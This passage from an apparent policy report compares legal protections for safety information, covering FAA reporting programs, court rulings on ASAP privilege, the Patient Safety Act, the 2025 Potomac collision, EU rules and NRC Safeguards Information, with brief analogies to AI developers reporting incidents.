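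The Act also gave the FAA 180 days, until November 2024, to "review and update" Part 193 so that it protects information from the agency's voluntary safety programs. The Act named five programs and allowed the Administrator to add others. There is no sign of a resulting rule. eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?* shows that the central section of Part 193 had the same wording in June 2026 as in 2001, including a passage on sharing that mentions other agencies but not third parties. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated that September, lists no proposed or final rule on the subject. The FAA may have carried out the review without publishing anything. It has begun to address third parties in individual orders. Its 2025 proposal would require private members of the safety team to promise in writing to keep protected information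 secret before they receive it.

### Section 44735: protection without a finding

For its best-known programs, the FAA no longer depends on section 40123 alone. In 2012 Congress added 49 U.S.C. 44735, which bars the agency from releasing certain safety information to the public. The agency need not first find that disclosure would discourage submissions. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* covers voluntary submissions from several named programs, including the flight-recorder program and the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which airline employees report safety problems. It also covers reports that companies submit in connection with a safety management system, a company's formal process for finding and reducing risks. This applies even where a regulation requires the company to have such a system, so Congress чhas protected some compulsory safety information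 too. The protection ends once everything likely to identify the submitter has been removed.

Section 44735 restricts only federal officials. Airport managers pointed this out when the FAA proposed to require safety management systems at airports, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Regulatory Alert*. State and local governments own many airports, so those airports could face the same problem Santa Clara County had with its parcel map.

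### The airline's own copy: *Cali* and *Lexington*

Section 40123 restricts disclosure by the FAA Administrator and those who receive information from the Administrator. It does not restrict an airline that holds its own employees' reports. Plaintiffs who sue after a crash can therefore request the reports directly from the airline in discovery, so airlines have had to argue for an evidentiary privilege that the section does not mention.

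One airline persuaded a court to protect its employees' reports. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, the airline refused to give the plaintiffs 23 documents from its employee reporting program. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), Judge Marcus of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida declined to apply the privilege for a company's critical evaluation of itself. But he thought that forced disclosure created a genuine risk of "a meaningful and irreparable chill" on reporting, so he used the federal courts' power to develop new privileges and created a qualified one for these reports. Plaintiffs could overcome it only by showing that they had a highly specific need for the documents and could not get the information elsewhere.

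Comair tried to get the same protection after one of its jets crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. The plaintiffs wanted certain ASAP reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), Comair admitted that Congress had not created a privilege for the reports but asked the court to read one into section 40123. It argued that the program would otherwise "wither and die". Claims Journal (2008) reported that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union had filed briefs in favor of confidentiality.

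A magistrate judge ruled against Comair in January 2008, and Judge Karl Forester of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky upheld the ruling the next month in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008). The court found that the text and history of section 40123 showed a concern with release to the general public, and it did not consider giving the reports to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order a public release. It also noted that Part 193 itself allows disclosure by court order. The court gave *Cali* little weight because that decision came before Part 193. It said that if disclosure to plaintiffs endangered air safety, Comair and its supporters should ask Congress or the FAA to change the law. Comair handed over the reports the following month, according to AIN's *Comair ruling threat to safety, says RAA* (2008).

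Later judges have sided with *Lexington*. After a Colgan Air flight crashed in Clarence Center, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, the plaintiffs asked for all of the airline's ASAP reports since 2005. Colgan relied on *Cali*, but in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York ordered it to produce the reports. Chief Judge William Skretny noted that other federal courts had not followed *Cali*, and that Congress had considered the worry that people would be reluctant to report and had specifically protected cockpit voice recordings in litigation, but not ASAP reports.

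*Lexington* is the better reading of the statute, and the 2024 amendments strengthen the case for it. Sixteen years after Comair lost, Congress amended the sentence that Comair had relied on, but extended it only to third parties that receive information from the Administrator. The program survived, since Congress named it in 2024 as one that the FAA should protect. But its survival does not show whether the result is good for safety, because employees may now leave out details that a plaintiff's lawyer might use. None of these rulings relied on a measurement of that effect.

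An AI developer with only a law like section 40123 behind it would be in Comair's position.

### A real privilege: the Patient Safety Act

Congress gave hospitals the protection that Comair wanted in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which creates a privilege for "patient safety work product". This includes reports and analyses that a hospital or other health care provider assembles for, and sends to, a patient safety organization. It also includes the organization's own analyses and the provider's internal deliberations about what to report. Plaintiffs cannot obtain any of this in discovery, even from the hospital, and cannot use it as evidence. The privilege also applies against regulators, licensing boards and FOIA requesters. In a criminal case, a judge can allow disclosure after reading the material privately, if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case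 and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a civil fine.

The privilege does not cover medical records, billing records or other original records, and a hospital cannot make them privileged by sending copies to the organization. A patient injured in surgery can still get the chart and question the surgeon under oath, but cannot get the hospital's later analysis of why the operation went wrong.

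The Act ties the privilege to work done for a separate patient safety organization, so a judge can ask whether a hospital really prepared a document for that organization. Otherwise, a hospital might describe almost any embarrassing document as safety analysis. The organization must register with the Department of Health and Human Services and work with more than one provider, which lets it compare errors that a single hospital would rarely see. Health insurers cannot serve as patient safety organizations, and the department's rules also exclude bodies that license, accredit or regulate providers, so a hospital does not have to report its errors to anyone who can punish it. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA preferred to receive reports directly so that it could press the airline to fix the problem and check that it had.

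Courts have narrowed the privilege most where state law already requires hospitals to keep records of errors. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital asked for the incident report. The hospital had created the report in its patient safety system, but Kentucky's rules already required hospitals to keep incident reports. The state's Supreme Court held that the information normally found in such a report was not privileged. Two years later, the same court softened its position in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. It held that a hospital that meets its state reporting duties can keep the rest of its patient safety material privileged, but if the hospital neglects those duties, a judge can review the material and release what the state required.

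Florida went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), where the state's Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents. The court held that records Florida law required the hospital to create or keep were not patient safety work product, even though the hospital had put them in its patient safety system. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, read the Act more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). It rejected a trial judge's view that a document qualifies only if its sole purpose was reporting to a patient safety organization.

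The state rulings have a sensible basis, since a hospital should not be able to hide a record the law requires by filing it in a privileged system. But they make the privilege hard to rely on, because a nurse describing an error cannot easily know which parts of the account state law would have required anyway. A similar privilege for AI developers would have the same problem in any state that requires them to record or report incidents.

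## Aviation reporting programs: relief from penalties and what the data achieved

Section 40123 keeps an airline employee's report from the public, but a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude probably worries more about a suspended license. Airlines worry about fines. The FAA addresses both concerns through four reporting programs, each with its own promise about penalties.

| Program | What goes in | Who decides | What the reporter gains |
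|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports from anyone in aviation, sent to NASA | NASA removes names; the FAA decides whether to waive a penalty | The FAA cannot use the report for enforcement, and may waive the penalty if it learns of the violation elsewhere |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees' reports at companies that have joined | A committee of the company, the employees' union and the FAA | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report |
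| Flight data monitoring | Flight-recorder data from an airline's aircraft | The airline, under a plan the FAA has approved | The FAA does not use the data for enforcement, except over criminal or deliberate acts |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | A company's report of its own violation | An FAA inspector, with a manager's agreement | No civil penalty for the company |

### NASA as neutral recipient

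The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

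The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975. It soon concluded that more information would come in if NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, received the reports. NASA's system opened a year later.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how reporters' identities are protected. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts then delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. The FAA promises not to ask for the identities, and it does not use the reports in enforcement. These protections do not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA sends crime reports to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, all with the names still on them.

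The returned strip also has a use for the pilot. Suppose air traffic control notices the wrong altitude and tells the FAA. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement case has found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
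4. The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The strip is that proof. Unlike most of the protections described so far, the NASA waiver still helps if the FAA has already heard the same facts from someone else. A pilot who suspects a controller has noticed the mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it.

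### A committee that can say no

The Aviation Safety Action Program, whose reports Comair and Colgan Air failed to keep from plaintiffs, operates within individual companies. The airline signs an agreement with the FAA and usually with a union, and each sends a representative to a review committee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) asks the representatives to reach consensus, meaning an outcome that each can accept even if some would prefer a different one. If they cannot agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report. In 2018, Congress made the process more favorable to employees by establishing a presumption that a report qualifies, which the committee can overturn after review (FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* reprints the provision).

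Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it. The employee may have to complete training or another corrective step, and loses the protection if they don't. The airline cannot use the report to discipline the employee, but it can still act on what it learned independently of the report.

The committee must exclude reports that appear to involve what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It also excludes reckless conduct, intentional violations (except in some emergencies) and events outside the employee's job. It may exclude a repeat of a violation it has already dealt with.

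How an excluded report can be used depends on why it was excluded. In a Big Five case, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence and the company can use it to discipline the employee. For the other exclusions, the FAA's representative passes on only basic facts, such as the flight number, the time and the apparent violation. Investigators must then build a case without the report itself, though an employee who misjudged the rules may still have alerted them to the violation.

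In surveys from 2005 to 2007, committee members said the exclusion then in use, "intentional disregard for safety", was hard to interpret. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned that decisions about what to exclude could become purely subjective, and wanted the program to exclude accidents outright, as NASA's does. The 2020 guidance defines reckless conduct and intentional conduct separately, which helps, but it still does not list accidents as an exclusion.

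### Flight data monitoring

Airlines run programs called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, in which software searches flight-recorder data for events such as an unusually steep approach. The FAA receives aggregate results. Under a 2001 regulation, the FAA does not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees unless the data reveal a criminal or deliberate act. Many airlines let only a designated "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, connect a flight to its crew.

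The recorder collects data automatically, so it captures events that a crew did not notice or did not think worth reporting. It captures much less about why those events happened.

### What a company must do to avoid a fine

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is the one most like what an AI developer might want, because the company itself confesses. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets five conditions:

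1. The company notifies the FAA immediately, and within 24 hours of detecting the apparent violation, before the agency has learned of it by other means.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. It does not show a lack of qualification or raise a reasonable question about it.
4. The company acted immediately to stop the conduct, in a way that satisfies the FAA.
5. The company has a "comprehensive fix", or is developing one, with a schedule and a later self-audit to check that it worked.

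A sister program for breaches of the drug- and alcohol-testing rules words the second condition more simply, as a requirement that the violation be "inadvertent" (AIN, *FAA Outlines Limits of Voluntary Drug/Alcohol Disclosure*, 2018).

The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident or incident. A company must also normally report a violation before the FAA learns of it, but the agency can relax this rule if it learned of the violation from an employee's Action Program report or during an audit that the company volunteered to conduct jointly with the agency. Without the exception for employees' reports, an airline could lose its chance of leniency because a pilot reported first, and managers might discourage pilots from reporting.

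If the FAA accepts the disclosure, it takes no action against the company, but it closes the case only after the company completes the fix and self-audit. If it rejects the disclosure, it can use the whole report as evidence, unless it rejected the report because there was no violation. A company whose report fails the test is therefore treated more harshly than most employees whose reports the committee excludes.

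Relief from penalties helps only when someone has broken a rule. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model may not have broken any rule, in which case a promise to waive penalties offers it no benefit.

### Southwest Airlines, 2007 to 2008

An FAA directive required airlines to inspect the fuselages of certain older Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks at set intervals. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, and it disclosed the lapse on March 15. Under the slightly different terms then in effect, the FAA sent a company a letter of correction instead of imposing a civil penalty if it accepted the company's disclosure.

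To qualify for relief from penalties, a company had to have stopped the violation. Southwest told the FAA that it had, but it kept flying the uninspected aircraft until March 23. The FAA's supervising maintenance inspector for the airline accepted the disclosure and did not ground the aircraft. The FAA later counted 1,451 flights by the 46 aircraft in the nine days from the disclosure to March 23, on top of nearly 60,000 before it. Inspections eventually found cracks in six of the aircraft.

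Two other FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, had objected to how their office was treating the airline. They took their concerns to Congress and testified before a House committee in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million penalty in March 2008, about a year after the disclosure, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The department's inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between Southwest and the FAA office that oversaw it. The office had repeatedly let the airline disclose missed directives without making sure it fixed the cause. So the written conditions were adequate, or nearly so, but the person responsible for them did not apply them.

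Congress responded in 2012 by requiring the FAA to check whether an inspector had already discovered the violation. Under current guidance, the agency also checks whether the company has previously disclosed a violation with the same root cause, but it still decides case by case whether to cover a repeat violation. A senior manager must now agree before an inspector accepts or closes a disclosure. But that manager normally works in the same office as the inspector, and in the Southwest case the problem was the office itself. A reviewer from another office would be a stronger safeguard.

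### Protecting staff and protecting firms

The FAA asks a company for proof of a repair but asks a pilot mainly for prompt honesty, because leniency toward a company can prolong the danger as well as weaken deterrence. An airline that skips inspections saves money each day it keeps flying, and it controls whether the violation stops. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude gains nothing, and the violation is over by the time the pilot writes the report, so leniency sacrifices only some deterrence.

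The two kinds of protection overlap only partly. An accepted Action Program report protects the employee, but the company must make its own disclosure if the report reveals that it also broke a rule. The company's disclosure covers an employee only if the company's faulty procedures directly caused the employee's mistake, the employee told the company immediately, and the company immediately told the FAA about both the mistake and the procedures. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes an individual who had to go to court before the D.C. Circuit held that he could claim the disclosure policy's protection.

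Protecting staff also does not oblige the airline to do anything. If a review committee recommends that the airline change a checklist, the airline can decline. The program's manager then records the refusal and the reason in a database.

### Pooling the reports

A problem that one airline sees only once or twice may occur every week across the industry. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) to combine Action Program reports, flight-recorder data and government records. By September 2020 it held data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99 percent of air carrier operations.

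Access to the airlines' confidential data is deliberately limited. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, holds the data. A participating airline can compare its own record with the pooled results but cannot look up a named competitor. A board of government and industry members approves studies of the data. Airlines joined on the understanding that the FAA would not use the pooled data for enforcement.

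The inspector general found that FAA inspectors got little from the system. A 2013 audit reported that their access to its confidential data was limited. In 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still did not show them national trends that could have improved their oversight. Inspectors made little use of even the non-confidential data, because they had no guidance on it and could find similar information elsewhere. The FAA also lacked a robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. It had always intended the system to predict risks before they caused accidents. In 2013 that was several years away, and in 2021 the FAA did not expect to finish the work until 2025.

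Withholding the raw reports from inspectors is defensible, because the program would not receive them otherwise. It is much harder to defend withholding de-identified national trends, because a trend across 41 airlines does not implicate any particular airline or person.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

People use these programs. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month at the start and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), according to NASA, and its total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, and air traffic controllers sent 266. The charter industry's much smaller Action Program received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025 (Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*).

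NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, or roughly one for every 280 reports, but it does not say how many of the alerts led to a repair. NASA, which runs the program, says the data contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. It also says the program played a key part in developing crew resource management, a method of training crews to communicate and share decisions.

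The evidence doesn't establish that voluntary reporting caused aviation's fall in fatal accidents, although advocates often credit it with the decline. Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, cockpit alarms for terrain and traffic, better simulators and new compulsory rules, and no comparable group of airlines went without reporting. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

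Report counts cannot settle the question either, because they depend on people's willingness to report as well as on how much goes wrong. The Air Charter Safety Foundation took a fall in its 2025 report volume as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but it also planned to watch for "reporting fatigue", which would produce the same fall. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed. That is about as much as anyone can claim for these programs, but the data are still useful as long as someone acts on them.

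### The Potomac collision, January 2025

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet from an airplane landing on that runway.

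The NTSB published its final report on the DCA midair collision on February 17, 2026, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026). Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, had given Congress the full analysis a few days earlier. Her *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) lists the warnings that several separate systems had collected about helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

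| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet of an airplane, including 348 within 500 feet |
| The FAA's automated risk-detection system | October 2021 to December 2024 | An average of 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude |
| Cockpit collision alarms ordering pilots to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
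| Pilots' Action Program reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls |

The automated system counted about 15,000 encounters over the whole period, but its threshold was wide, and many of them would have been routine passes in which the helicopter crew had the airplane in sight. The radar tracks within 500 feet are harder to dismiss as routine. They outnumber the pilots' reports about four to one, though they cover a longer period.

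Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar tracks to count close encounters. ASIAS had access to the automated system's data and the cockpit alarms, but nobody there actively monitored them. FAA staff did review individual alerts from the automated system, mostly to check whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of the 874 alerts around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during those years. The reviewers did not normally look at voluntary reports.

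Some of those who could have reduced the danger never learned of it. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, took part in ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, but it could not see the radar or automated data. Most helicopter operators did not know that they had been setting off alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no program to monitor its helicopters' flight data. Its pilots had filed no hazard reports about near collisions in the area.

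The airport's controllers did know about the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled hearing little back from senior management. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

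Controllers have their own version of the Action Program, which received 520 reports related to the airport between 2011 and 2023. Controllers told investigators they were comfortable using it. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organization, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not talk to the NTSB until her retirement was final. Protecting people who file reports does not stop managers from punishing them for raising the same issue in a meeting.

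According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to regularly review the routes and the available data, its failure to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board also found failures by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army, and listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

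Most of the evidence was position data that the FAA could already obtain without a pilot admitting a mistake, but the agency did not examine it, so confidentiality is not to blame for most of this failure. The NTSB now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. The FAA could publish positions and distances without weakening the promises that encourage voluntary reports, because that data would not expose anyone's candid account of a mistake.

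### Europe's combined system

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff to report certain serious events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and protects those who do. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone can report other hazards voluntarily. The national authorities send their data to a central European repository.

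The protections apply to both mandatory and voluntary reports. Employers may not penalize staff over what they report, and national authorities may not record personal details in their databases. Governments may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. A person loses protection if they commit willful misconduct, or if they seriously disregard an obvious risk and profoundly fail in their professional responsibility. The Action Program has a similar exclusion for reckless and intentional conduct.

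Most of these protections are for individuals. The promise about inadvertent violations is not limited to individuals, so a company could try to rely on it. But the Regulation has no equivalent of the detailed terms the FAA offers companies that disclose and fix their own violations.

Europe requires reporting but also keeps a voluntary channel open, which addresses the FAA's objection to compulsory reporting. Compulsory reporting seems sensible for events serious enough that people should not be free to stay silent, but the rule's existence is not evidence that people report more candidly in Europe than in the United States.

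The Regulation also sets deadlines for dealing with a report. When a company identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. The American guidance requires a company that discloses a violation to include a schedule for its repair, but the controllers who wanted Route 4 moved had no comparable deadline to hold the FAA to. A European-style deadline might not have changed the FAA's decision, but it would have made it harder for the agency to go a decade without giving a clear answer.

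## Nuclear Safeguards Information and the industry's private reporting channel

The Safeguards Information (SGI) rules concern theft and sabotage, so they usually don't cover an ordinary safety fault, such as a valve that sticks. They bind even the company that wrote the information down, and they don't reward a nuclear plant for reporting a weakness. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own private channel for frank criticism of safety.

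### Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act

Congress added section 147, now 42 U.S.C. 2167, to the Atomic Energy Act in June 1980. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue whatever rules or orders are needed to "prohibit the unauthorized disclosure" of a nuclear company's detailed security measures (Counsel Stack, *Safeguards information*). The NRC (2024) explains that this means measures protecting nuclear material and vital plant equipment, along with the location of that equipment.

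The NRC must also determine that releasing the information could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm to the public or to national security, by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. Even then, the section allows only the minimum restrictions needed to prevent that harm. It does not let the NRC withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments from the public, or withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress.

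The section cites FOIA's Exemption 3, so the NRC can refuse a request for SGI without showing that the information is commercial or that the company customarily keeps it private.

The penalties for breaking the SGI rules apply to far more people than those for leaking PCII, which cover only federal employees. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the agency can fine anyone who breaks the SGI rules, whether or not they hold a license, and a willful violation is a felony. In principle, a plant engineer could go to prison for publishing their own report. The duty to protect the information continues after a person leaves the job.

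Section 147 does not stop the NRC from penalizing a plant for a weakness that the company reports, and it creates no evidentiary privilege.

### One weakness, from the first report to the repair

Suppose a security engineer at a nuclear plant notices that a new storage shed blocks the cameras' view of one stretch of fence, where the alarm has also been unreliable. The engineer writes this up for the plant's managers.

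Information qualifies as SGI without an application. Under 10 CFR 73.21, reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, each person who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI must protect it. The detailed requirements for power plants are in section 73.22. According to eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, they cover security plans, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations and the size and weapons of the guard force. They also cover the parts of an audit or evaluation that disclose uncorrected weaknesses in a plant's security, so the engineer's report is SGI as soon as it is written.

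An authorized person at the company designates the report as Safeguards Information. The first page gives that person's name, title and organization, the date, and a warning about penalties. Every page is marked at the top and bottom. When no authorized person is with the report, it must be in a locked security container that doesn't indicate its contents. The engineer can type the report only on a computer that isn't connected to any network unauthorized people can use.

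The plant then hires a contractor to move the cameras. Before the contractor's staff can read the report, they must meet three conditions:

- They have a need to know, because they cannot do the job without it.
- They have passed an FBI criminal history check, which uses fingerprints.
- A background check shows that they are trustworthy and reliable. At a minimum it looks at their employment history, education and personal references.

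None of them needs a government security clearance. The plant can send the report by an ordinary courier that tracks its packages, sealed in one envelope inside another. The inner envelope bears the SGI marking, and the outer one is opaque and doesn't indicate what is inside. The plant can email the report only with NRC-approved encryption.

A visiting inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also needs a reason to see the report, but is exempt from both checks because of their job. The exemption also covers several other groups, including state and local officials who plan for or respond to emergencies, and members of Congress who request SGI for oversight. The NRC decided that fingerprinting these people would disrupt inspections and slow communication in an emergency. The inspector may treat the blind spot as a violation and start an enforcement case.

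Repairing the cameras does not automatically make the report public. The NRC can lift the designation, and others can do so with NRC approval or in consultation with whoever made the designation. Before anyone releases details of a corrected weakness, the rule calls for an assessment of how disclosure would affect plants with similar security systems. This is sensible, since another plant might have the same weakness.

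A less strict category, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, covers information whose release would do less harm. The NRC created it by order after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when it extended SGI duties to companies that had never had them, such as some makers of products containing radioactive material. Section 73.23 now applies it to research and test reactors that hold less sensitive nuclear material. The conditions for access are much the same, but a locked file drawer or cabinet is enough for storage.

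### When a citizens' group asks for the report

Suppose the company applies to build another reactor on the site, and its security plan relies on the same stretch of fence. A local citizens' group wants to challenge the plan in the licensing hearing. It must state its objection as a contention, a specific issue with enough factual support to show a genuine dispute, so it asks for the engineer's report.

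To establish a need to know in a hearing, the group must show that it needs the information to raise or argue a specific contention, and that the person who will read it can use it effectively. A retired plant security manager working for the group would probably qualify, while a member with no relevant training might not. The company that wrote the report would normally decide whether the group has a need to know, but in this case the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide because they also hold a copy. If the group disputes their decision, the presiding officer rules on it. An NRC rule of March 2008 provides for review of such rulings while the case is still going on.

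The reader must also pass the criminal history and background checks. In these cases, the NRC's Office of Administration decides whether the reader is trustworthy. The agency first planned to let the hearing's presiding officer review a refusal, but a commenter pointed out that the same officer might later have to judge the credibility of a person whose private life they had just examined. Under the final rule, someone outside the case reviews the refusal.

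If the group succeeds, its representatives sign nondisclosure agreements and read the report under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. Filings that discuss the report go into a part of the electronic docket that only authorized participants can open, and the presiding officer closes the hearing to the public while the parties argue about it. NRC tribunals worked this way before section 147. In 1977 an appeal board ruled that the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group opposed to the Diablo Canyon plant in California, could have qualified experts examine relevant parts of the plant's security plan under a protective order.

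A state government objected to several parts of this process when the NRC was writing the 2008 rule. It argued that a group's opponent might decide whether the group could see the evidence, and that to prove its need the group might have to reveal its legal strategy or the identity of an expert it did not plan to call. The NRC answered that even an opponent must follow the rule, that an independent officer settles disputes, and that a group reveals most of its strategy anyway when it files its contention. It added that SGI needed protection even if this somewhat prejudiced a group's case.

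The agency's reply doesn't solve a more basic problem, which is that a group may need the report to write the specific contention required to get access to it. The NRC has eased this by letting would-be parties seek access before their contentions are due, but they still have to guess from public documents that something worth seeing exists. In the example, the group would have little reason to suspect a blind spot unless somebody told it, and anybody who knew the details and told it would be breaking the law.

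### What the courts have required

Federal courts have given the NRC considerable discretion, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against it in 2006. The same Mothers for Peace group had challenged a planned spent-fuel storage facility at Diablo Canyon because the NRC had refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The NRC argued, among other things, that a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security questions. The court rejected all of the agency's reasons and held that secrecy might change what the public could see but did not excuse the NRC from doing the analysis.

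The NRC then did the analysis and found no significant impact. The group asked for a closed hearing where it could examine the sensitive material behind that finding. The agency refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2011. Under the two decisions, the agency had to consider the danger but did not have to let its critics examine the sensitive material it relied on. Both decisions were about environmental review, so they do not settle how much the agency must show a group that directly challenges a plant's security plan.

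The NRC has avoided setting a general rule on whether a group can file SGI with an appeals court, even under seal. The state government wanted the right written down, but the agency replied that such filings had been rare and that anyone considering one should contact its solicitor, who represents the opposing side in the appeal.

Recent changes to hearings may make access harder in practice. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after the presiding officer admits a contention, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) had also proposed in March to require groups to appear through an attorney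 and to end most of the staff's duty to disclose documents, partly because applicants must disclose much of the same material. Shorter schedules are a reasonable aim, since past hearings often took years, but fingerprinting and background checks also take time. A group that waits several weeks for clearance to read one report loses a larger share of a six-month case than of a three-year one.

### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

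The case for SGI is fairly strong for a single report. A description of the blind spot would be useful to an intruder until somebody moves the cameras. Full classification would protect it, but the contractor and perhaps some of the plant's own guards would need clearances, and the repair could take much longer. SGI lets the people who can fix the problem learn about it quickly. Its handling rules also make an exception for emergencies, so a plant reporting a serious security event does not have to find an approved secure telephone first.

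The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether plants fix the problems they find. Anyone can read and criticize a general security rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), for example, criticized a June 2026 NRC proposal, saying it would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their defenses. But the group cannot check whether a particular plant's security plan would stop an attack, so it has to rely on the NRC's judgment, which it doubts.

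People who handle SGI also have a reason to mark too many documents, because failing to mark one can bring a penalty, while marking a harmless one is mostly an inconvenience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged a tendency to "err on the safe side" and said it might make changes if this became a problem. It refused to let parties in hearings label a document as possibly containing SGI and leave the decision to its staff, because it expected them to use the label without thinking. It offered the staff's advice instead.

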